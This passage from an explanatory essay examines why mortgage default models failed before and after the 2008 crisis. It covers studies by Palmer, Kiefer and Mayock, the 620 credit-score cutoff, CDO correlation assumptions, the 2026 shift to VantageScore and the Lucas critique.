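Here t is the age of the loan in months, and λ₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. X contains the facts about the loan, plus the past year's change in local house prices. The first factor scales the baseline up or down. This model can adjust its risk estimate as house prices change, unlike a logistic regression that uses only facts from the day of the loan.

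However, house prices are not an independent cause of defaults, because easy lending can push prices up and a wave of defaults can push them down. To address this, Palmer used the part of each city's price movements that its earlier history would have predicted. American cities that had much larger swings in house prices than others between 1980 and 1995, before subprime lending became widespread, also tended to have larger swings in the 2000s, but they did not have faster growth in subprime lending. If defaults rose more in those cities when prices fell, local lending was therefore unlikely to be the reason.

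He found that a 10 percent fall in house prices raised the default rate by about 50 percent. Four other ways of isolating price changes gave broadly similar results. One of them used price news that reached a city through its residents' Facebook friends.

Palmer then used the model to predict how many borrowers would default within five years under different house prices. The table shows the results from the July 2025 revision of his paper.

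| | With the prices 2003 borrowers faced | With the prices 2006 borrowers faced |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 borrowers | 10% | 21% |
| 2006 borrowers | 17% | 36% |

With the prices that 2003 borrowers enjoyed, fewer than half as many of the 2006 borrowers would have defaulted. The supposedly sound 2003 borrowers would have defaulted twice as often if they had bought at the wrong time. When Palmer gave both vintages the same average price path, the gap between them shrank from 26 points to between 8 and 12, depending on whose prices he used. (These gaps do not match the differences in the table exactly, because he replaced each borrower's local prices with a vintage's average.)

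Palmer attributes about 60 percent of the differences between vintages to house prices and at most 30 percent to looser underwriting. Prices and the recorded facts together explain 93 percent, which is a serious problem for the theory that lenders lost soft information. Under that theory, borrowers who were worse in ways nobody recorded should have defaulted more often even after Palmer allowed for prices and recorded facts, but he found only weak evidence that this mattered much.

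False records also explain only a small part of the increase in defaults. The share of loans with a hidden second mortgage rose by about 10 percentage points between 2003 and 2005. Using other researchers' estimates of how often such loans went bad, Palmer calculates that hidden second mortgages explain 3 to 4 percent of the increase. Misreporting of all kinds may explain a further 3 percent through its effect on house prices.

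His estimates still allow the theory a larger role than the 93 percent suggests, because they compare 2003 with 2006 and cannot detect a decline that took place between 1997 and 2003. By Rajan and colleagues' own measure, much of the change had happened by 2003, since interest rates already followed the recorded facts far more closely than in 1997.

Palmer also notes that his 30 percent includes the effects of unrecorded changes that accompanied the recorded ones. Suppose lenders made more loans with small down payments and also stopped telephoning employers. The model would attribute the damage from both changes to the down payments, because only the down payments are in the data. A model can therefore explain nearly everything after the fact and still attribute part of it to the wrong cause.

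On the other hand, his data included each borrower's debt-to-income ratio and whether the borrower lived in the house. Rajan and colleagues' list of inputs had neither, though they say they controlled for all the hard information available to investors. If the risks these inputs measure grew between 2001 and 2004, a model that included them might have predicted some of the defaults that theirs missed, and those defaults would not be evidence of lost soft information.

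### Models also failed after the boom

All of these studies used subprime loans from around the boom, so they cannot show whether default models work well at other times. Kiefer and Mayock used a much broader database, which covered 37 to 70 percent of the American mortgage market in the years they studied. It included subprime loans, loans that banks kept, and loans sold to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

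They took the 13 vintages from 2004 to 2016, fitted a separate model on each, and used every model to predict defaults in every vintage. This gives 169 combinations, and they ran the whole exercise separately for loans to buy a home and loans to refinance one. Their measure of error was

100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

A result of −50 means the model predicted half as many defaults as occurred, and +100 means it predicted twice as many. Rajan and colleagues used the opposite sign.

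A model could become badly wrong within a year. A logistic regression fitted on 2006 loans predicted 37 percent too few defaults among 2007 home buyers and 52 percent too few among people who refinanced in 2007. Another model, fitted on 2007 home buyers, 11.8 percent of whom defaulted, predicted 363 percent too many defaults among 2015 buyers, only 1.4 percent of whom defaulted. Models did much better when conditions stayed similar. One fitted on 2012 home buyers was off by no more than 20 percent for buyers in each year from 2013 to 2016.

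Kiefer and Mayock then tested the models with perfect foresight by adding the actual changes in county house prices, county unemployment and national mortgage rates over the 24 months after each loan. This reduced the 2006 model's error for 2007 loans from 37 to 12 percent for home buyers, and from 52 to 32 percent for refinancing. Models used across longer gaps still had large errors. Even with these figures, a model fitted on 2015 home buyers predicted 74 percent too few defaults for 2005.

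Something besides the economy may have changed, but the result could also come from fitting the model on a single vintage, whose data cover only the economic conditions that followed that year. House prices rose by an average of 11 percent in the two years after the 2015 loans were made, so the model fitted on those loans had little data on how a housing slump affects defaults. It could therefore have predicted defaults poorly even with the right economic forecast.

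### Would a more flexible model have helped?

The fixed weights of a logistic regression may be too simple, because a low credit score might matter a great deal when the down payment is small and hardly at all when it is large. A random forest can find such combinations. It consists of many decision trees, each of which puts a loan through a series of tests, such as whether the credit score is below 640, and then predicts whether the loan will default. Kiefer and Mayock used 2,000 trees and counted a loan as a predicted default if at least 70 percent of the trees predicted one.

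The forest usually did worse than the logistic regression, even with perfect foresight, which suggests that the regression's rigid formula was not the only reason it failed. A forest fitted on 2007 home buyers predicted 543 defaults among 2015 home buyers, but 9,619 occurred. The researchers suggest that forests are most useful with many inputs, most of them irrelevant, whereas mortgage records contain a few inputs that mostly push risk in one direction.

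Kiefer and Mayock's way of counting defaults may also have put the forest at a disadvantage. For the logistic regression, they added up probabilities, so a loan with a 10 percent risk counted as a tenth of a default. For the forest, they counted only loans above the 70 percent cutoff, which they chose using 2004 loans. A cutoff that gives the right total in 2004 could be far off in 2015, even if the forest still ranked loans well by risk. The result is good evidence that flexibility alone does not protect a model against changing conditions, but weaker evidence that machine learning is worse at this task.

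### Why the weights change when lenders do not

The estimated effect of the recorded facts on default risk varied greatly with the year of the loan. Having almost no down payment instead of a large one raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points for 2007 home buyers and by 0.9 points for 2016 buyers. A credit score above 800 rather than below 550 reduced the chance by 36 points for 2007 buyers and by 4.8 points for 2016 buyers.

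Kiefer and Mayock explain this with a simple piece of algebra. Suppose that what makes people default is a trigger, such as owing more than the house is worth, and that its effect never changes:

chance of default = β₀ + β₁ × chance of trigger

When a lender makes the loan, the trigger lies in the future, so the model has to use a recorded fact x, such as the loan-to-value ratio, to predict it:

chance of trigger = δ₀ + δ₁x

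Putting the second equation into the first gives

chance of default = (β₀ + β₁δ₀) + β₁δ₁x

The weight on the recorded fact is therefore β₁δ₁. Even if β₁ never changes, the weight changes whenever δ₁ does, and δ₁ depends on how house prices change. If prices soar, the down payment has little predictive value because hardly anyone ends up owing more than the house is worth. The down payment largely determines who does if prices fall sharply.

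The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which surveys the same American families over time, shows how much δ₁ can change. In the surveys from 1999 to 2003, a loan-to-value ratio ten points higher raised a homeowner's chance of owing more than the house was worth two years later by about 1 percentage point. The same difference raised it by 3.8 points in 2007 and 5.3 points in 2009. If owing more than the house is worth adds 20 percentage points to the chance of default (an invented figure), the correct weight for ten points of loan-to-value ratio would rise from 0.2 percentage points of default risk to about 1.1, even if lenders didn't change how they lend.

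The same survey shows that some recorded facts are more reliable. The relationship between a family's ratio of mortgage payments to income in one survey and its ratio in the next was quite stable throughout. The loan-to-value ratio was the main problem, because its meaning depends on the housing market.

Kiefer and Mayock cite research suggesting that people choose how much to borrow partly based on where they expect house prices to go. If so, the loan-to-value ratio reflects borrowers' expectations as well as their finances, and those expectations were much more accurate from 2003 to 2006 than afterward.

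### Training on good years and bad

If weights fitted on one vintage reflect only that vintage's economy, fitting a model on many vintages might improve its predictions. Kiefer and Mayock tested this by leaving out one vintage at a time, fitting a model on the other 12, and predicting defaults in the omitted one. The table shows the results of the logistic regression for home buyers.

| Vintage left out | Share that defaulted | Error without foresight | Error with perfect foresight |
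|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.1% | +47% | −7% |
| 2006 | 8.6% | −29% | −16% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −55% | −4% |
| 2008 | 8.4% | −45% | −6% |
| 2012 | 2.1% | +68% | −1% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | +111% | +32% |

Mixed data included borrowers' behavior in a slump, but it was not enough on its own. The model predicted something closer to an average year every time, with too many defaults in good years and too few in bad ones. When it also had perfect foresight, it came within 4 percent of the number of defaults among 2007 home buyers, the worst vintage in the data. This strongly supports the house-price explanation, or at least one based on the wider economy.

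For home buyers, a wider mixture of loans usually helped the logistic regression avoid its most extreme errors. But Rajan and colleagues had warned that collecting loans over a longer period would probably make the problem worse, because it would combine loans that lenders had made under different incentives.

There are two reasons not to conclude that lending made no difference. The model for 2007 learned partly from loans made in 2006 and 2008, and no investor in 2007 could have known how those would turn out. If lenders were careless in all three years, the weights would already reflect some of that carelessness. And the results for refinancing were much worse. The model for 2007 predicted 79 percent too few defaults, while the one for 2015, with foresight, predicted 563 percent too many. (The table gives identical errors with and without foresight for refinancing loans in 2006 and 2007,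 which looks like a slip, so the figure for 2007 deserves some caution.)

Training the random forest on a mix of vintages did not stabilize its predictions. It overpredicted defaults among 2007 home buyers by 216 percent, worse than any forest trained on a single vintage, though it avoided the most extreme underpredictions.

### What is left for changed lending

Kiefer and Mayock find securitization an unsatisfying explanation for why default models fail. The share of new first mortgages going into private securities, which lack government backing and included the subprime deals, fell from 42 percent in 2006 to 2 percent in 2019. Yet a model fitted on 2009 loans, even with perfect foresight, overpredicted defaults by 42 percent for 2015 home-purchase loans and by 52 percent for refinancing loans.

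A failed forecast is not, by itself, evidence that lenders stopped screening, because default models can fail badly without a private securitization boom. The models' errors from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were rising, and their larger errors for low-documentation loans are more specific evidence that screening changed.

But lenders became much stricter after the 2008 crisis, so the years that followed do not show what happens when lending stays the same. The average credit score of people who refinanced rose from 695 in 2007 to 754 in 2010. If lenders also became stricter in ways that the records do not show, models fitted on earlier loans would predict too many defaults, as many of them did. Lenders still kept only 37 percent of first mortgages in 2019, compared with 23 percent in 2006. Most of the rest went to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac or into securities backed by another government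 body, Ginnie Mae.

The table below shows how much remains unexplained in three of these studies after accounting for house prices. Kiefer and Mayock's figures also account for unemployment and mortgage rates.

| Study | Before allowing for house prices | After allowing for them |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan and colleagues, 2005 loans | Error of 8.3 points | 4.9 points, or 59% of the error |
| Rajan and colleagues, 2006 loans | Error of 15.1 points | 6.1 points, or 40% of the error |

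| Palmer, 2003 and 2006 loans | Gap of 26 points | 8 to 12 points, or 31% to 46% of the gap |
| Kiefer and Mayock, 2007 home buyers | 37% of defaults missed | 12% of defaults missed |
| Kiefer and Mayock, 2007 refinancing | 52% of defaults missed | 32% of defaults missed |

These percentages can't be averaged because they measure different things. Kiefer and Mayock's 32 percent is a share of all defaults, while the 40 percent from Rajan and colleagues is a share of a forecasting error. Palmer attributes at most 30 percent of the gap between two vintages to looser underwriting. A default model could have predicted part of that gap, because down payments and other recorded facts had changed. His estimate therefore includes changes that a good model would have accounted for, whereas Rajan and colleagues are looking for changes that no model could have detected.

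The studies also start at different points. Rajan and colleagues' model was fitted on loans going back to 1997, before most of the growth in securitization, while Palmer's comparison begins in the middle of the boom. Kiefer and Mayock's 2007 figures come from a model fitted on 2006 loans, so lending had only a year to change, and most of their borrowers were not subprime. In every case, what remains after allowing for house prices includes anything else the researchers left out or measured badly, so it does not directly measure lenders' screening.

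Even perfect data would not give a single correct share for house prices, because careless lending and falling prices multiply each other's effects. Suppose that 5 percent of borrowers would default if lenders were careful and prices were rising, that careless lending doubles the rate, and that a fall in prices doubles it again. With both, 20 percent default, an increase of 15 points. Removing either one would lower the rate to 10 percent, so each seems to account for 10 of the 15 points.

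## Did the use of the models change lending, or did securitization?

Rajan and colleagues compared years in which lenders sold few of their subprime loans with years in which they sold most of them. Their data can't show that default models changed lending, because that would require comparing lending with and without a model in use. The rating agencies began to model individual mortgages in the mid-1990s, according to MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), a history based on 87 interviews, mostly with people who built, traded or rated these securities. The agencies were therefore already adopting such models when the data begin in 1997.

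Long before statistical default models existed, lenders grew careless about the loans they sold. In the 1880s and early 1890s, American companies issued bonds backed by farm mortgages in the West. Their local agents generally worked on commission and approved loans too freely, which is partly why most of the companies failed in the depression of the 1890s. According to MacKenzie, similar problems undermined every wave of American mortgage securitization before 1930.

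So securitization can damage lending even without models. But the models of the 2000s may have made the damage larger, or shifted lending towards particular kinds of loan. Lenders could have stopped looking closely at borrowers who scored above a cutoff, issuers could have designed pools to do well on the models, or the models could have made credit cheap enough to push up house prices.

### Borrowers at 619 and 621

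American lenders made far more loans to people with credit scores just above 620 than to people just below it, though the two groups were almost equally risky. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces this cutoff to research that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released in the 1990s, which associated about half of all defaults with scores below 620. The cutoff is useful to researchers because people on either side of it also borrowed at the same time and faced the same house prices.

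In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared securitized subprime loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. They argued that investors bought loans more readily above 620, so a lender was more likely to get stuck with a loan below that score and had more reason to investigate the borrower. If so, loans just above 620 should default more often than loans just below it, even though the borrowers' scores are slightly better. The loans just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often. The difference appeared only among loans for which a lender's own inquiries could matter, and the researchers concluded that securitization had weakened subprime lenders' incentive to screen.

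Bubb and Kaufman (2014) explain the jump differently in *Securitization and moral hazard*. They trace the cutoffs to guidelines that told lenders how to assess borrowers, rather than to rules about which loans investors would buy. Their 2011 working paper attributes those guidelines to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A lender that follows them examines applicants below 620 more closely, whether or not it plans to sell the loan. This can make sense even for a lender that keeps all its loans. If an interview costs the same for every applicant but uncovers fewer bad risks as scores rise, then above some score it costs more than it saves.

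An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. A lender has 100 applicants with a credit score of 619 and 100 with a score of 621, and 10 people in each group would default. It interviews only the applicants at 619 and refuses 40 of them, including 6 who would have defaulted. It then sells 80 percent of the loans it makes in each group.

| | Score of 619 | Score of 621 |
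|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 60 | 100 |
| Loans that default | 4 (6.7%) | 10 (10%) |
| Loans sold | 48 | 80 |
| Share of loans sold | 80% | 80% |

These investors have no preference between loans above and below 620. But a researcher who sees only the sold loans will find 48 below the line and 80 above it, with more frequent defaults above. This makes it look as if investors preferred loans above 620 and the lender responded by getting careless. Only the last row shows the lack of preference, and filling it in requires data on the loans that the lender kept.

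Bubb and Kaufman point out that Keys and colleagues had data only on securitized loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data that let them measure the probability of securitization, and found that lenders changed their screening at cutoffs where that probability did not change. They concluded that researchers cannot use the cutoffs to learn how securitization affects screening.

*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) extended the analysis to prime loans and loans that banks kept. It found that securitization affected screening in one part of the market, low-documentation subprime loans, where both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them mattered. The effect of securitization on these loans therefore remains in dispute.

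This disagreement matters less for whether models changed lending. A credit score is the output of a statistical model, and on both accounts lenders investigated some people less because their scores were above a certain number. Keys and colleagues argue that the number mattered because investors cared about it, while Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders would have used it even for loans they meant to keep. Bubb and Kaufman's reply weakens the case against securitization but strengthens the case that using a model changes lending. The evidence is also unusually clean, because neither house prices nor the growth of securitization can explain a difference between loans to borrowers with scores of 619 and 621.

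However, the effect occurs at a single credit score, so it cannot by itself explain why the models got worse from year to year. If lenders had followed the 620 rule since the 1990s, the loans used to fit the models already reflected it. A fitted model becomes wrong when lenders adopt a cutoff, move it or start to rely on it more heavily.

Scores may have had a much larger effect by making large-scale subprime lending possible, which is the subject of Martha Poon's *From new deal institutions to capital markets*. Before scores, lenders mainly tried to separate acceptable borrowers from unacceptable ones. With a score for each applicant, they could instead lend to people at many levels of risk and charge riskier borrowers more. MacKenzie, who draws on Poon, says that scores and the models built on them made subprime lending easier, and that its growth in turn encouraged the use of both.

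If Poon is right, the missing comparison is hard even to describe. Without credit scores, the subprime market would have been much smaller, not just the same market with more attentive loan officers. It might have had little securitization to study.

### Building a pool to suit the rating

Issuers designed mortgage securities with the rating agencies' tests in mind. MacKenzie calls this "reactivity", a term from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder for the effects of an evaluation on what it evaluates. *The Role of Ratings in the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, by Akos Rona-Tas and Stefanie Hiss (2010), discusses reactivity together with endogeneity, in which a rating alters the risk it is supposed to measure. For example, a low-rated borrower may default because her lender charged her more. An issuer that picks loans to suit a rating is reacting to it, whereas a borrower can default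 because of a higher payment without knowing she was rated.

The rating agencies made it fairly easy to design mortgage pools to pass their tests. They compared each pool with a benchmark pool and, for each difference, raised or lowered the required cushion against losses by a set amount. An issuer that knew these amounts could work out which loans to add or remove without running the agency's model. MacKenzie does not report that issuers ran the agencies' mortgage models themselves, but this is weak evidence that they didn't, because most of the agency staff he interviewed rated other products.

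He does give one clear example of issuers shaping pools to fit the rating agencies' test. The agencies required larger cushions against losses for pools concentrated in one region, so issuers spread their pools across the country as widely as they could. The agencies presumably wanted this, since a slump in one city would then do less harm.

A test that looks only at a pool's average credit score is easier to pass without reducing risk. Suppose that 2 percent of borrowers with a score of 720 default, 5 percent of those with 670, and 12 percent of those with 620 (invented figures). One pool has 1,000 loans, all at 670. Another has 500 loans at 620 and 500 at 720. Both pools average 670, but the expected number of defaults is 50 in the first and 70 in the second.

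| | All loans at 670 | Half at 620, half at 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 670 | 670 |
| Expected defaults | 50 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| Default rate | 5% | 7% |

A pool split evenly between borrowers scoring 620 and 720 has the same average score as a pool of borrowers who all score 670, but 40 percent more defaults, because risk rises faster as scores fall. Replacing a borrower at 670 with one at 620 raises the default risk by seven percentage points, while replacing another with one at 720 lowers it by only three. If a rating agency sets the cushion against losses by the average score, an issuer can use strong loans to offset very weak ones, and lenders will find buyers for loans they might otherwise have refused to make.

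Whether this worked depended on the agency and the date. According to MacKenzie, all three main agencies originally judged pools as a whole. From the mid-1990s they added models of individual loans, called Levels at Standard & Poor's, Mortgage Metrics at Moody's and Resilogic at Fitch. A model that adds up the risk of each loan will correctly predict 70 defaults in the mixed pool. But Moody's only began to develop M3 Subprime in 2005, so averages are most likely to have mattered in its earlier subprime ratings.

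Investors could be misled even if the agency was not. Some buyers of the riskier layers asked for the "loan tapes", the electronic records of each mortgage in the pool. MacKenzie says these buyers sometimes found that the averages in the offering documents concealed too many very risky mortgages, and demanded that the issuer change the pool. This shows that such pools existed, but not that anyone built them to exploit a model, because a lender that makes all kinds of loans and sells whatever it has will produce a mixed pool anyway.

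Even a model of individual loans gives the same prediction for two borrowers with identical files. If investors use such a model to judge files, the loss of soft information is also a form of reactivity.

The agencies may also have relaxed their own standards. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released many of their e-mails in April 2010, and MacKenzie thinks these suggest pressure to protect market share and some internal doubt about the ratings. He also cites a study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery that found that the part of a deal rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth from mid-2005 to mid-2007, after adjusting for the quality of the loans. If agencies gave generous ratings to keep customers, the cause was the agencies' interest in fees rather than issuers' skill at satisfying a model.

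MacKenzie doubts that this decline explains very much. It reduced the layers beneath the AAA securities from around 24 percent of a typical deal to 19 percent. But subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 defaulted between 12 and more than 300 times as often as Standard & Poor's had assumed, depending on their rating.

Most investors in these securities worried more about early repayment than about default. Borrowers usually repaid early when interest rates had fallen, so the investor could only lend the money again at a lower rate. Borrowers who had not verified their incomes repaid more slowly, and MacKenzie quotes a 2006 industry report according to which investors paid a premium for their loans despite the greater credit risk. Investors' preference for slower repayment thus gave lenders a reason to ask for fewer documents that did not come from any default model.

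### What a correlation of 0.3 did to the market

The best evidence that a model's design changed lending concerns the models that rating agencies used for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), rather than mortgage default models. A CDO buys a pool of debts and sells layers of securities backed by them, much as a mortgage trust does. From the late 1990s, banks increasingly built CDOs out of layers of existing mortgage securities.

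Banks had usually found the middle layers of mortgage securities, typically rated BBB, hard to sell. Buyers were often careful, since they would lose money once losses had used up the thin protection below their layers. Some had their own default models, and one such buyer told MacKenzie that as late as 2001 to 2003 they might get a week to study the loan tapes. Many deals could not go ahead without a buyer for these layers, so a lender whose loans looked bad risked having the deal fail.

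A CDO could take BBB securities from many deals and turn most of the pool into new securities rated AAA. The AAA rating is reasonable only if the BBB securities are unlikely to default together. If 20 securities each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting and their defaults are unrelated, the chance that ten or more default is about 7 in a million. If they all default together or not at all, that chance is 10 percent.

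Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly. Moody's used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB securities unprofitable. With 0.3 they were very profitable, and in 2006 banks issued $307.7 billion of CDOs backed by mortgage securities and similar assets. By then CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB subprime securities.

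The CDO managers who replaced the old buyers were less able to turn down securities. They earned their fees by completing a CDO, so they had to buy something, and some bought even when specialists thought the returns no longer justified the risk. The time for studying the loans, previously a week, often shrank to less than a day. Some managers still tried to be selective, and one told MacKenzie that his firm avoided securities from the subprime lender Ameriquest. But demand from CDOs exceeded supply, so issuers with poor reputations could still sell their BBB layers.

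Around 2006, CDO specialists at one rating agency tried analysing mortgage-backed CDOs by starting from the underlying mortgages, and found a correlation of about 0.8. Their method was simple, rating these CDOs was not their job, and they never wrote up the result.

For a rough comparison, banks also built CDOs from tranches of other CDOs that held corporate debt. To rate these, the agencies looked through both layers of packaging and analysed the corporate debts directly, which made the deals less profitable. That market stayed far smaller than the market for CDOs of mortgage securities. Two markets are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, but comparing them comes closer to testing how a model affects a market than comparing years of low and high securitization does.

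The last step, from CDOs to careless lending, has weaker support. MacKenzie calls it a plausible hypothesis that CDOs loosened lending by driving out the investors who checked the loans. CDOs were also only one source of demand for the higher layers of mortgage securities. The claim that 0.5 would have ended the business comes from one interview.

Standard & Poor's does not seem to have chosen 0.3 cynically. Another interviewee said the agency chose it partly for consistency with the figure it used for companies in the same industry, which some people thought too cautious. Using mortgage data could have given an even worse answer. One analysis that MacKenzie cites found an average correlation of only 0.06 between losses on pairs of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002, when house prices were mostly rising.

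Issuers made matters worse when they responded to the older test by spreading each mortgage pool across the whole country, because the pools then resembled one another. Combining many of them in a CDO added little further protection, but the CDO model counted the benefit of diversification a second time. The issuers' response to one model had made an assumption of another model wrong.

### Did cheaper credit make the models look good?

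Default models may also have helped create the conditions in which they seemed accurate. When a model predicts few defaults, credit becomes cheaper and more people can bid for houses. This raises prices, so borrowers who run into trouble can sell instead of defaulting. A new model fitted to these loans then estimates a lower risk for such borrowers than the old one did, and credit becomes cheaper still. Ashcraft and Schuermann described part of this loop, noting that rating agencies asked for smaller cushions against losses when the housing market was strong.

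The loop can operate even if borrowers are no better at paying than before. Suppose that 15 in every 100 borrowers have trouble paying. While house prices rise, 11 of them sell and four default. When prices fall, none of them can sell for enough to clear the debt, and all 15 default. A model fitted on loans from the period of rising prices will predict four defaults for as long as prices keep rising.

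Rising prices clearly did hide risk. During the mild recession at the start of the 2000s, the share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments doubled within six months and stayed high for two years. House prices kept rising, however, and most investors lost nothing, even in the lowest layers that the agencies considered investment grade. To many people this looked like a stress test that the securities had passed. A Moody's report of February 2001 remarked on how often its staff heard that no asset-backed security had ever defaulted. (That was not quite true.)

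It is harder to show that credit raised house prices in the first place, because rising prices also encourage lending. A lender worries less about a borrower whose house gains value every year, so if lending and prices rise together, either could be the cause.

*The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2009) found that from 2002 to 2005, lending grew unusually fast in zip codes with many subprime borrowers, although incomes there were falling relative to other places. People with weaker incomes would not normally be able to borrow more, so this suggests that lenders had become more willing to lend. The growth was also associated with more securitization. But lenders might have been more willing to lend in those places because they expected house prices to rise, so the finding does not settle the question.

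Favara and Imbs (2015), in *Credit Supply and the Price of Housing*, studied states that removed limits on branches of out-of-state banks after 1994. In those states, banks increased their mortgage lending and house prices rose. Mortgage companies not covered by the branching rules did not increase their lending in the same way, so a general surge in demand for houses is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that more credit can raise house prices, but the extra credit came from a change in banking law, so it is not evidence about the effects of default models.

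Other evidence suggests that credit to risky borrowers was not the main cause of the boom. In *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016) found that mortgage borrowing grew across all income levels, and that middle-income and richer borrowers accounted for much of the later increase in defaults. This fits the explanation that most people, including lenders, expected house prices to keep rising. Palmer's finding that subprime lending grew no faster in cities prone to large price swings is also evidence that subprime credit alone did not cause the boom.

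There is good reason to think that credit added to the boom, but much less reason to think that credit caused most of it. The share due to default models is smaller still, and nobody has measured it. Low interest rates and money from abroad also made credit cheap, and lenders would have passed some of this on to borrowers even if they had assessed each one by hand. MacKenzie thinks that funding from securitization contributed to the bubble, but says that it was not the only cause.

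Predictions may also have affected defaults as the market fell. In 2006, dealers launched the ABX, a set of indices based on the cost of insuring subprime securities against default. Its prices reflected the defaults that traders expected, and auditors pressed banks to use them when valuing their holdings. By early 2008, those prices implied almost total losses on BBB securities. Critics of valuing assets at market prices argued that it forced banks to report losses so large that they cut back on lending. Subprime borrowers could then no longer refinance when their low starting rates ended, so some defaulted. MacKenzie thinks the valuations may have helped cause the defaults they predicted. If so, this is endogeneity in Rona-Tas and Hiss's sense, though it came from market prices rather than a default model.

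### Letting lenders choose the score

A recent change in American policy makes it easier to see how a credit score might alter the loans it describes. For decades, lenders that sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to use one version of the FICO score, now called Classic FICO. In April 2026, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, announced a pilot for a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, as ABA Banking Journal reported in *HUD, FHFA roll out plans for new credit scoring in mortgages* (2026). About 50 lenders took part. In September, the FHFA opened the score to every lender approved to sell to the two companies.

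A person's FICO score and VantageScore can differ a great deal. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, gave the example of borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708 (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). The difference affects what borrowers pay because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjust the price of each loan according to the score. Lenders previously had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the price. Since October 1, both companies have applied the same prices to both scores without any deduction.

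Lenders have adopted VantageScore quickly in some respects. Bolivar reports that 37 percent of the conventional applications lenders created in Fannie Mae's underwriting system in September included one. The three largest lenders offered it by early October, according to Finkelstein (2026), in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*. But a 44-year industry veteran expects it to take a long time to become standard, according to Once (2026), in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*. FICO's newer score, 10T, is not yet eligible for loans sold to the two companies.

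Supporters of the change reasonably argue that the newer scores can use rent payments and changes in a borrower's balances over time, so a higher score may reflect something true about the borrower that Classic FICO missed. Competition may also make scores cheaper. In *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac to Accept New Credit Score Models* (Meenan, 2026), Bob Broeksmit, head of the Mortgage Bankers Association, welcomes the change on grounds of cost and access and says that both newer models have already been tested and validated.

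Lenders may use whichever score is higher. Suppose two scores are equally accurate but differ by 20 points for every borrower, and each is higher half the time. A lender that always uses the higher score raises its average recorded score by 10 points compared with using only one of them, although its borrowers are no safer. The choice matters most for borrowers near a cutoff. The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* gives the invented example of a borrower with a FICO score of 612 and a VantageScore of 628, who would meet a lender's minimum of 620 only with the VantageScore.

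It is unclear how much of this will happen. Rocket Mortgage plans to make VantageScore its preferred score for eligible loans that it makes directly to consumers. A lender that uses the same score for everyone cannot pick the higher one for each borrower, although it can still choose the score that suits its customers best overall. Pennymac requires both scores on VantageScore loans that it buys from other lenders. Buyers who see both scores can at least tell when a lender has used the higher one.

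The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many borrowers with lower scores or small down payments, will accept the newer scores from January 2027 under a stricter rule. If a lender submits more than one kind of score, the lowest result counts. But a lender does not have to submit more than one, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*. A lender can therefore still look at both scores and submit only the better one.

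Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could charge more to cover the extra risk, but this might drive away some of the borrowers they want to keep. *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice* (Rossi, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on an analysis of 200,000 loans, argues that higher charges could move borrowers with scores between 660 and 740 to the FHA, and the loans of those with scores of 760 or more into private securities. The two companies' response to the scores would then change their mix of borrowers.

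Tests on old loans cannot show whether lenders will pick the higher of two scores. In April, Fannie Mae planned to publish VantageScores for loans it had acquired between April 2023 and September 2025, and FICO 10T scores for loans going back to 2013. Analysts can use these records to check how well each score would have ranked past borrowers. But lenders could not use either score to sell those loans to Fannie Mae, so they had no reason to pick the higher one. They first had that reason in the May 2026 pilot, and a 24-month record of defaults on the pilot's first loans will not be complete until May 2028.

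## Is this the Lucas critique, Goodhart's law, or both?

In the 1970s, governments tried to steer their economies with statistical relationships that had held for years, and many of those relationships soon broke down. The American economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may change under another because people adapt to the policy, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, who remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it as a target or control. Rajan and colleagues conclude that default models are "subject to a Lucas critique". They are right about part of the mortgage story, but some of what lenders and issuers did fits Goodhart's law better, and neither idea covers a fall in house prices with outside causes.

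### How a new policy spoils an old equation

In 1976, Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. He summarized such a model in one line:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is whatever the government or outside events determine, such as a tax rate, and ε(t) is a random shock. The letter θ stands for the estimated parameters, such as the share of extra income that households spend. (This θ is unrelated to the one in Rajan and colleagues' theory, which was a borrower's chance of repaying.) To compare two tax policies, an analyst put two series of tax rates into the model and kept θ the same.

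Lucas objected that θ is a summary of people's decisions. How much of a tax cut a household spends depends on how long it expects the cut to last, and therefore on how the government usually behaves. So he described policy as a rule with parameters of its own, λ:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

The term η(t) covers the part of policy that follows no rule. The economy then develops according to

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

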